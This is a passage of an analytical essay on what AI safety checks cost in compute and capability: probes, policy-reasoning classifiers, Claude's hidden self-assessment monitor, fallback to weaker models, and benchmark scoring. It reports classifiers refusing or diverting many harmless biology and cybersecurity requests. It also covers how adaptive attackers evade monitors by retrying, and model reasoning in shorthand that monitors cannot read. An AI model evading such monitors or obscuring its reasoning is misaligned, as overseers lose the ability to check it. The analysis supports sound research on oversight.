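The researchers also found that a probe could work well on short prompts and fail on long ones. Many probes average their scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. Using the highest score instead of the average helped, and it adds almost no computation at inference. Training the probes on long prompts also helped, but it made training take more than ten times as much computation. None of the new designs did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. Kramár and colleagues consider that problem extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, for any monitor to solve. A probe may be a good replacement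 for a classifier that uses more computation and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker.

### Models that reason about a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. If the other 84% went to producing answers, safety reasoning added about 19% (0.16/0.84) to the compute used for answers. The 16% is a maximum, so the typical figure is lower. OpenAI didn't name the launches or define total compute.

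OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. It uses more compute than a classifier of the same size because it processes the policy along with the conversation and writes out its reasoning.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 300 trillion operations for a conversation of 1,500 tokens. A classifier with 10 billion parameters that reads the conversation once adds 30 trillion, an overhead rate of 0.10. A reasoning model with 10 billion parameters might read the conversation and a policy of 2,000 tokens, then write 500 tokens of reasoning. It would process 4,000 tokens and add 80 trillion operations, a rate of about 0.27. If a small classifier first picks out the 5% of conversations that need this treatment, the rate falls to a little over 0.01, plus the overhead of the small classifier.

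OpenAI selects conversations this way for biology and self-harm. For image generation and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner instead evaluates the output step by step to block unsafe results in real time. This probably takes more compute than reviewing a few selected conversations, but OpenAI doesn't break down the 16% by product.

The company accepts the extra computation because it can change a written policy faster than it can retrain a classifier. It often launches a model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice. If it also reduces the compute, the overhead measured at launch will be higher than the long-term overhead. But a model is likely to be closest to the frontier at launch, so overhead matters more then for the comparison with rivals.

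The extra reasoning doesn't always make the check more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of the method, on complex risks. Developers with enough examples may therefore be able to reduce the overhead without losing accuracy, if their policies rarely change.

### Checks by the answering model itself

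A model can also do its own safety reasoning. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models its safety policies during training and has them consider those policies as they work on an answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. This doesn't require a separate classifier, but the model may write extra tokens. If 50 of 1,000 reasoning tokens are about whether the request is allowed, the overhead rate for the reasoning is 50/950, or about 5%.

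The computation a model uses to reason about safety is difficult to measure. Reasoning about what the user wants could serve both safety and the quality of the answer, so someone would have to decide how to count it. OpenAI gives no figure for this computation. Comparing a model with and without its external checks would not measure it, since the reasoning takes place in both cases.

Anthropic has a safety check whose computation is easier to count, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. The user doesn't see the assessment.

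Self-assessment uses little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. Claude can reuse these results, so it only has to process the instruction and write the assessment, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an assessment takes about 10 output tokens and adds less than 2% to inference compute, as measured on production traffic. These figures are plausible, because the average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample had 607 output tokens, and 10 more would add about 1.6%. However, Zhang and colleagues say an assessment includes a one-sentence explanation, which would usually need more than 10 tokens by itself. Perhaps Claude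 writes the explanation only when it flags something.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so they don't account for harm that both checks missed. Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, so a developer of small models could not expect the same protection from the same 2% overhead.

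Self-assessment runs in addition to the checks that block an answer. Business Today reports that it has been running since June as a passive monitor on a large part of Claude's traffic, and that Anthropic still relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful requests as they happen. When the researchers used it to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts had failed and try again. A developer that runs both kinds of check on the same traffic therefore has to add their overheads together. If a probe and classifier add 1% and self-assessment adds just under 2%, the total is just under 3%.

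### Very expensive checks on very few actions

Even an extremely expensive check could have a low overhead if a developer reserved it for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. If an action with this treatment costs *m* times as much as usual and a fraction *q* of actions receive it, the overhead rate is

*t* = *q* × (*m* − 1)

In the earlier example, spending 100 times the usual amount on one action in a thousand raises the total cost by 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. The extra money could pay for several independent reviews of that action, or for a different model that the developer has tested much more thoroughly.

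The 10% figure assumes that the developer has already found the one risky action in a thousand, without using any computation or making mistakes. Suppose instead that a detector finds risky actions with the accuracy that self-assessment achieved on high-priority conversations, catching 94% with a false-positive rate of 1%. In 1,000 actions, it would usually flag the one risky action, along with about 10 harmless ones. Using 100 times the usual computation on those 11 or so actions would raise the overhead rate to about 108%. The detector would also miss 6% of risky actions, which would get no extra computation.

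To keep the overhead under 20% in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% or lower. That is demanding but possible. Anthropic's probe and classifier together flag only 0.05% of traffic, although they cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finding every action that could have catastrophic consequences is a much broader task. A developer could also add a check that uses a moderate amount of computation between the detector and the final treatment, so that most false positives never reach the stage that uses the most computation.

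In some settings, a developer can restrict risky actions in advance instead of searching for them. Companies give a few trusted people access to a bank account and make everyone else submit a request, rather than trying to predict which employee will misuse it. A developer could likewise require AI systems to go through a heavily checked route to transfer large sums or change the next model's training. Risky actions could then be identified by the permissions they require, without a classifier.

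This works less well when the danger lies in information. A question about a toxin may come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack, and neither needs special permission to ask it. Harm can also build up over many requests that each look ordinary. Anthropic therefore groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night, which requires checking all traffic before anyone knows which requests matter.

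## How much capability the lost computation would have bought

On coding tasks from late 2026, doubling the amount spent on each task raises the score of a typical leading model by about 5 percentage points. For the same spending, safety checks with an overhead rate of 1% therefore lower the score by less than a tenth of a point, and checks with a rate of 24% lower it by about a point and a half. The loss is larger for a model whose score still rises steeply with spending, and there is no loss where more computation no longer helps.

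### How a model uses more compute

A developer can let the model reason for longer before it answers. Most leading models have several effort levels and generate more tokens at the higher ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for high school students, Mythos used about 42,000 tokens per attempt at low effort and about 100,000 at the "xhigh" level.

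The lost computation could also be used to generate several answers and pick the best. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a checker always recognises a correct answer. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 51% for two attempts, 76% for four, 94% for eight and 99.7% for sixteen. Going from eight attempts to sixteen adds less than 6 percentage points. Real checkers make mistakes, so the gains often stop sooner, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

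In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) call longer reasoning sequential scaling and making several attempts parallel scaling. Which works better depends on the model and the difficulty of the task, and many systems combine them. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of 2025 work on ARC-AGI puzzles. In such a loop, a system writes a program to solve one puzzle and repeatedly improves it. Several copies of a model can also divide up a task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic reports 88.0% for a single Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for its best group of agents, which used more tokens.

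The developer can also use a larger model, which needs more computation for each token. A better model can outperform a worse one no matter how much extra reasoning the worse one does. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 software tasks, Fable 5 at medium effort outperformed every other model at any effort level, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. But better training may explain part of that lead, so the result doesn't show how much size alone would help.

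### How scores rise with spending

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, publishes the most detailed figures on spending and performance. Its test, CursorBench, uses coding tasks from real sessions in the editor. According to Epoch AI, the tasks include finding bugs, planning changes and reviewing code. Cursor runs most models at several effort levels and calculates the cost per task from each model developer's token prices. When only the effort level changes, this cost is a reasonable substitute for compute.

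The table uses results from CursorBench 4.1. The points per doubling are the gain in score divided by the number of times the cost doubled.

| Model | Score, lowest to highest effort | Cost per task | Points per doubling, whole range | Points per doubling, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.8% to 48.4% | $0.08 to $1.14 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% to 54.4% | $0.44 to $8.63 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
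| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% to 58.1% | $1.43 to $11.88 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 53.4% to 61.3% | $4.26 to $48.11 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% to 40.9% | $0.98 to $7.60 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% to 65.4% | $1.26 to $10.67 | 6.5 | 2.4 |

Every model in the table improved with more spending, but each gained less per doubling of spending in the last step than it averaged over the whole range. Some steps are noisy. On the previous version of the test, Cursor gave Opus 5.5 a score of 56.0% at both $3.97 and $6.98 per task, and the company warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

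The curves don't always flatten within the range that developers offer. On CursorBench 3.2, an older and easier version, Cursor found that Fable 5's score rose from 65.2% at $6.80 to 70.5% at $17.32. Over the three steps in that range, it gained 3.5, 4.5 and 3.7 points per doubling of cost, so the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of cost.

One would expect a logarithmic rise if tasks vary widely in how much computation they need. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, 5 might need between one and two units of compute, 5 between two and four, 5 between four and eight, and so on. Each doubling then adds 5 points but takes twice as much additional compute as the one before. The curve flattens when the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any length of reasoning. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a similar pattern mathematically by treating inference as a random walk through a network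 of skills that the model has learned. Their theory also allows for sudden jumps, when longer reasoning lets a model do something it couldn't do before.

On some tests, more reasoning no longer raises the score. Mythos 5 scored 98.3% on the olympiad at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the same score, 97.5%, for high and maximum effort on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

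The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were once a good example of how much extra compute could improve a model's results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in late 2024 at a setting that cost less than $10,000 in total, and 87.5% at a much more expensive one. The next year, a costlier version of the released model didn't do better. ARC Prize measured 60.8% for o3 at $0.50 per task and 59.3% for o3-pro at $4.16. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at 98.5%. Nobody can measure the effect of safety overhead on a test that models solve this easily, but the overhead might still matter on harder tasks.

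### The loss at equal cost

Suppose a developer has a budget *C* for a request and its checks have an overhead rate of *t*. If the answer uses *A*, the checks use *t* × *A*, and together they use the whole budget:

*A* + *tA* = *C*, so *A* = *C* / (1 + *t*)

The unconstrained model, which here means the same model with its checks switched off, can use all of *C* for the answer. If the score rises by *b* points per doubling, it is *a* + *b* × log₂(compute), where *a* is the score at one unit of compute. The difference between the two models is

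loss = *b* × log₂(*C*) − *b* × log₂(*C* / (1 + *t*)) = *b* × log₂(1 + *t*)

Developers with different budgets lose the same number of points if their curves have the same slope, because the budget cancels out. For a small overhead, the loss is about 1.44 × *b* × *t*, where *b* is the number of points gained per doubling of computation and *t* is the overhead as a fraction. With *b* = 5, checks have to add about 15% to the computation before they lower the score by one point.

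Real curves aren't straight, so the table also shows the loss for Opus 5.5 on CursorBench 4.1 at two starting budgets. Maximum effort costs $11.88 per task and is on the flattest part of the curve. High effort costs $3.87 per task and is at the top of the steepest part, where the score rises by about 10 points each time the cost doubles. The estimates assume that the score changes linearly with the logarithm of cost between the effort levels Cursor tested.

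| Overhead rate | Loss if *b* = 5 | Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Opus 5.5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 5.3% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 19% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 23.7% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |

Anthropic's newest published classifier has an overhead of 1% and its oldest 23.7%. The 5.3% rate comes from Amodei's figure for bioweapons classifiers, and 19% is OpenAI's maximum. The 100% rate represents a check that uses as much compute as the answer.

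At 1% overhead, the loss is too small for an ordinary test to detect. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 problems, 0.07 points is about a third of one problem. At 23.7% overhead, the loss is large enough to notice on some tasks but still small compared with the differences between models. For about $3 per task on CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon scored 57.7%, Opus 5.5 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.2%. A customer who chose a lower-scoring model for coding would lose far more capability than they would from the overhead.

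Moving Opus 5.5 from medium to high effort costs $1.02 more per task and gains 4.5 points. Switching off checks with an overhead of 1% would save just under 3 cents on a medium-effort task. With the savings, a developer could run about one task in 36 at high effort, which would raise the average score by about 0.13 points. A developer already using maximum effort has no higher level to move to and would have to spend the savings on extra attempts or a different model.

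These losses are hypothetical for a developer that pays for checks out of its profits, as Anthropic at least partly does. Such a developer can use as much compute on each answer as it would without the checks, so the score stays the same. A weaker form of the equal-cost argument still applies, because the developer could have spent that money on better answers.

### Where the formula fails

The formula describes an average over many tasks. On a single task that the model either solves or fails, a small cut in compute usually doesn't change the result, but occasionally it turns a success into a failure. With an overhead of 23.7%, the answer gets 81% of the budget, so a task that needs half of the budget still succeeds, but one that needs 90% fails. A customer who cares about one particular task near the limit might have to pay somewhat more to get it done.

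Some models' scores also rise steeply from one effort level to the next. On CursorBench 4.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cost 24% more at its highest effort level than at its second-highest, and its score rose from 34.6% to 41.9%. An overhead of 23.7% could therefore lower this model's score by about 7 points, far more than the 1.5 points given by the formula with *b* = 5. On version 4.0, the same step raised the cost by 26% and the score by only 4.1 points, so part of the larger gain on 4.1 may be noise. Still, the difference is a good reason not to apply one slope to every model.

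#### When more reasoning costs less

A model that reasons more sometimes costs less in total because it needs fewer steps to finish. On CursorBench 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.0% for $8.64 at low effort and 60.4% for $7.22 at medium effort. It generated more tokens at medium effort but took 83 steps instead of 127. A model usually reprocesses the earlier part of the session at each step, so taking fewer steps may explain the saving.

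The effect is stronger in ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090 for the whole test, and 62.7% at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. It did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. With the harness that preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, and the cost fell from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at maximum effort.

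A developer in this position can't pay for safety checks by reducing the model's reasoning, because that would raise the bill. It would do better to keep reasoning effort at the maximum and pay for the checks separately. Improving the harness may also recover much more capability than the checks take away. OpenAI about tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. One change kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarised long sessions instead of cutting off the beginning. The model also generated fewer output tokens.

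More reasoning can even make the result worse. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort. A developer that cut safety checks and spent the savings on raising the effort from high to maximum would get a worse result there.

#### Limits on time

When a task has a deadline, delay matters as well as compute. Suppose the user needs an answer within 10 seconds and a check delays the model's start by 2 seconds, leaving it 8. If each doubling of its time adds 5 points, the loss is 5 × log₂(10/8), or about 1.6 points, even if the check uses hardly any compute.

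Agents' test scores can be sensitive to time limits. Anthropic changed the harness it uses for Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, partly because the old one caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at xhigh effort. The difference came from how the harness waited for commands to finish. A slow safety check before each command could also cause timeouts.

A developer can often make up lost time by using more compute. On BrowseComp, teams of three, five and ten agents were 2.2, 2.7 and 2.7 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens. The median speed with ten agents was 1.6 times that of a single agent on harder problems, but only 0.8 times on easier ones, because coordinating the agents took time. If the user will pay for speed, the developer can offset the delay that checks add, but this increases the total compute overhead.

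#### Scarce chips

The formula assumes that the developer keeps serving the same number of requests and gives each answer less compute. A developer that can't get more chips might instead keep the quality of each answer and serve fewer requests. With an overhead of 23.7%, it could handle about 19% fewer requests than it could without checks (1/1.237 ≈ 0.81). With an overhead of 1%, it could handle about 1% fewer. When the overhead is small, this loss is nearly proportional to it, and the loss doesn't shrink when the score curve flattens. If every chip is busy, a developer with the larger overhead could lose about a fifth of its possible sales, even if giving each answer less compute would have lowered its benchmark score by only a point or two.

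Such a shortage can persist even if inference gets cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect lower costs per request to increase demand, especially as people give models longer tasks. They compare this to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient engines led people to burn more coal in total.

#### Long agent runs

A small loss can grow when an agent has to succeed at many tasks in a row. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, the agent has a 90% chance of completing each, and one failure ruins the project. The project succeeds 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the time. If an overhead of 23.7% lowers the success rate on each task by 1.5 points, the project succeeds 29.4% of the time, a loss of 5.5 points. With an overhead of 1%, the loss is about 0.3 points.

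Subtracting 1.5 points at every step the agent takes would count failures twice, because the measured slope of 5 points already includes those that built up over the 32 to 144 steps Opus 5.5 took per task on CursorBench 4.1. If a task has 100 steps and succeeds half the time, a loss of 1.5 points on the whole task corresponds to a loss of about 0.03 points per step. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the real loss smaller than simple multiplication suggests. But an overhead that looks trivial on a single task could matter for projects much longer than the benchmark tasks.

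### The monitorability tax

Some safety measures change which model answers the question. A developer incurs what OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax" when it replaces a large model with a small one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor.

The safety overhead can be negative. On CursorBench 4.1, Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, scored 48.4% at maximum effort for $1.14 per task. Opus 5.5, a larger model, scored 42.7% at low effort for $1.43. Opus would cost about $2.45 per task to match Haiku's score, about twice Haiku's cost, assuming its score rises linearly with cost between low and medium effort.

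At higher scores, the comparison reverses. Sonnet 5.5, which is between Haiku and Opus in size, needed maximum effort and $8.63 per task to reach 54.4%, while Opus reached 54.5% at high effort for $3.87. Choosing Sonnet for its longer reasoning would mean a tax of about 123%, much more than any of the measured classifier overheads. Haiku didn't reach this score at any setting Cursor tested, so its tax there is undefined.

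These are differences in price, and Anthropic's margin may vary between models. Prices also don't measure how much easier the small model is to monitor. Sonnet used about 342,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, six times as many as Opus at high effort. The extra tokens give a monitor more to examine but make a complete review more expensive.

A small model isn't always the efficient choice, even when monitoring doesn't matter. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) compares three OpenAI models, of which Sol is the most expensive per token and Luna the cheapest. On its combined index of tests, Sol or Luna always matched or beat the middle model, Terra, for the same money. On CursorBench 4.0, however, Terra scored 41.3% for $5.14, while Sol took $8.23 to reach 41.7% and Luna never exceeded 35.9%. A developer would have to measure the capability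 lost to safety overhead on the tasks its customers bring.

Longer reasoning only helps a monitor that can understand it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3", in the notes it kept while solving puzzles. Astra also scored highest with the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize couldn't read. If developers have to give up such methods to keep the reasoning readable, the monitorability tax could be much larger than the cost of running a smaller model for longer.

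## What users lose when requests are refused or sent to a weaker model

A safety check that uses almost no computation can still keep a user from getting an answer. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic published results for both on four tests, and on three of them the scores differ by half a point or less. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable's classifiers sent a fifth of the attempts to a weaker model, and Fable scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos. That gap is more than twice as large as the drop in a coding score that a check with an overhead of 23.7% would typically cause.

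### What the classifiers stop

According to Anthropic, Fable's additional classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, developing frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). They cover whole subjects, while Anthropic's earlier classifiers mainly detect requests for help with weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough for biology and chemistry, so for now it diverts most requests on these two subjects, including harmless ones.

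The same flagged question to Fable can get a good answer from another model or no answer, depending on how the user reaches Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, the default is a refusal with a code for the reason. A developer can write software that retries the request on another model, or ask Anthropic to do so automatically.

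Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate for a particular user depends heavily on the work. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office work, and about 8% across its whole index of ten tests, mostly on scientific questions. ProgramBench, a programming test, is at the far end of the range. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable's classifiers block its tasks, so a Fable customer with that kind of work would in effect be using Opus. Mythos scored 84% to 93% on the test, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%.

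### The same weights with and without the classifiers

These are the four pairs of scores, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. Both SWE-bench tests use problems from real software projects, and OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model operates a computer.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Loss from safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 0.5 |
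| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 |

A half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is two or three of its 500 problems, which could easily be chance. The Terminal-Bench difference is harder to attribute to chance. Mythos led Opus by 5.3 points, while Fable led Opus by only 1.6, so diverting 20.9% of the trials removed about 70% of the stronger model's advantage.

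One would expect a smaller loss. If a fraction *f* of tasks goes to the fallback model, and those tasks are typical of the test, the combined score should be

(1 − *f*) × strong + *f* × fallback

For Terminal-Bench, this gives 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%. Fable scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points lower.

The flagged tasks may not have been typical. It isn't enough for them to be harder, because a task that is equally hard for both models costs nothing to divert. What matters is how much better the strong model would have done on the flagged tasks:

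loss = *f* × (strong on flagged tasks − fallback on flagged tasks)

Mythos would have to outperform Opus 4.8 by about 18 points on the flagged tasks to produce a loss of 3.7 points, compared with 5.3 points on the whole test. A gap that large is plausible because the classifiers look for cybersecurity, and Anthropic reports that Mythos is far ahead of Opus at skills such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

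Switching models mid-task could also hurt performance. When a classifier flagged a Terminal-Bench trial, Opus took over for the rest of the trial and had to continue the first model's plan in the time left. Opus's 82.7% comes from trials it ran from the beginning, so the formula leaves out any harm from the handover.

Chance could also explain the gap between 86.9% and 84.3%. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and Anthropic averaged five attempts at each, so the gap is about a dozen of 445 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, and a gap of 2.6 would not be unusual. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing Mythos's score on the tasks where Fable's classifiers intervened.

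Fable falls back to Opus on most biology requests, so users should expect roughly Opus's performance in that field. Anthropic tested Mythos and Opus on BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems. Mythos scored 83.9% and Opus 80.4% on the problems that people can solve, and 46.1% and 40% on the harder ones. A biologist whose every request went to Opus would therefore lose about 4 to 6 points on this kind of work, which is much less than they would lose if the requests were refused.

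### How the scoring rule decides the result

Outside testers could not repeat the comparison because they had no access to Mythos. They had to decide how to score a model whose requests are sometimes sent to another model.

Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable's own and ranked Fable first on its index, with a score of 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, even though Opus had answered 9% of the questions. If those questions were typical of the test, the blend formula gives Fable a score of a little under 54% without the fallback, so diverting them lowered its score by less than a point.

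Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Fable refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company also ran it with Opus as a fallback. It then calculated a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives both sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the Vals Index, a broad measure of economically useful work, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable fell from 2nd place to 94th.

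The two GPQA figures describe the same run. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of all questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. If Opus was right about 93% of the time on those questions, Fable refused about 40% of the test. A developer using Fable through the API would get 55.56% without the fallback to Opus and 93.18% with it. Neither figure measures how well Fable would score if it answered every question itself.

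Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the version released in September, also gives the number of diverted tasks on two tests, so readers can calculate the score on the tasks that Fable completed by itself.

| Test | Fallback answers count | Diverted tasks count as failures | Diverted tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

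Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. Of the 262 SRE tasks, 195 involved the fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable solved 28 of the other 67 by itself, and the fallback models helped solve 32 of the 195. The score for this run is about 11% if only the tasks Fable solved by itself count as successes, 23% if those solved with fallback help also count, and 42% if all tasks involving fallback are excluded.

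Leaving out the diverted tasks can distort the measure of the model's own ability, because the remaining tasks aren't a random sample. If the classifiers flag the hardest tasks, the score will be too high. Counting every diversion as a failure makes the score too low, because it gives no credit for correct answers from Opus. The most useful comparison for the equal-cost argument is between Mythos and Fable with its fallback on, over all the tasks. Among these tests, only Anthropic's four pairs provide it.

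Vals AI measured the original Fable at 80.52% on Terminal-Bench with the fallback on, 3.8 points below Anthropic's figure. Vals AI used maximum effort and Anthropic used high effort, and their testing software may also have differed. Setup can therefore change the score by as much as the safeguards did, which is a reason to compare Fable and Mythos only within one tester's results.

#### Agents' Last Exam

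*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law and manufacturing. More than 250 experts helped develop it. DeepLearning.AI reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed by itself, 17.6% on those where Opus took over, and 22.0% combined.

These numbers are inconsistent. If Opus took over on 35% of the tasks, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% would mean that Opus took over on only about 15%. Perhaps some refusals didn't lead to a change of model, or the evaluators calculated the rates on different sets of tasks. The discrepancy is small. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, lists 147 public tasks on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, and one percentage point of a set that size is one or two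 tasks.

GPT-5.5, which had no part in the diversions, passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed by itself and 24.0% of all tasks, so it did at least as well on the flagged tasks as on the others. Fable's pass rate was about 5 points lower on flagged tasks. This suggests that the weaker model or the handover caused the loss, rather than the difficulty of the tasks. With so few tasks, however, the 5-point gap could be chance, as could GPT-5.5's 2-point lead over Fable.

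#### Fallbacks that a tester might miss

A test can also make the loss look too small. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 200 security-related coding tasks and reported no content-policy blocks. But it ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which sends flagged requests to Opus. According to DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded any switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. After a second run with different software, Endor Labs (2026) reported that it had seen no fallback but had not tested well enough to rule it out. The strong results in that run make frequent fallback less likely. If Fable completed all 200 tasks itself, its cybersecurity classifiers can let ordinary repair work through.

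Some testers could not use the model at all. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days on models of this class to help detect attacks that extend over many requests. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private puzzles. The same rule applies to Mythos, so a comparison of the two models doesn't show this loss, but a company with strict confidentiality rules might lose access to both.

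### What a diverted request costs

When Opus answers a request meant for Fable, the price matters as well as the quality. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token as Fable. The Decoder reports that rerouted requests still count toward billing and push up the total, and Artificial Analysis includes fallback in the roughly $2,200 cost of running Humanity's Last Exam. Neither gives the price of a single rerouted request, which depends on when the classifier triggers.

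Take a request that would cost $1 on Fable, and assume that Opus would use the same number of tokens. If a classifier stops the request before Fable starts and the customer pays the Opus rate, the price is 50 cents. If Fable has almost finished when the classifier stops it, and Opus starts again, the customer could pay for both, or $1.50. With a fraction *f* of requests diverted, and *k* as the price of a diverted request relative to a normal one, the average price changes by a factor of

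1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)

At the Terminal-Bench rate of 20.9%, the average bill would be about 10% lower if *k* is 0.5 and about 10% higher if *k* is 1.5. On a test where each doubling of spending adds 5 points, spending 10% more adds about 0.7 points. So even if *k* is 1.5, most of the loss on Terminal-Bench would come from the weaker answers rather than the higher bill.

LatchBio, which makes software for analyzing biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and generated about 1,900 output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that output costs almost 10 cents, and the input costs extra. A customer without a fallback pays for this work and gets no result, so LatchBio recommends turning one on.

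Diverting a request to Opus at the start might save the developer computation, if Opus needs less computation than Fable, as the prices suggest, but diverting it later wastes the work Fable has already done. Opus also can't reuse the intermediate results that Fable stored while reading the conversation, because they are specific to Fable's weights. In a long agent session, Opus may have to process hundreds of pages of earlier work before it can start writing.

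### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable answered requests about frontier AI development itself instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus, but Anthropic deliberately made these answers less effective and didn't tell the user. According to the original description, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add "steering vectors" to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or switch in a small set of additional weights. These changes applied only while the model was answering flagged requests, unlike limits that a developer trains into the weights.

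The targets included software for training large models and the design of AI chips. Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms have little effect on people willing to break them.

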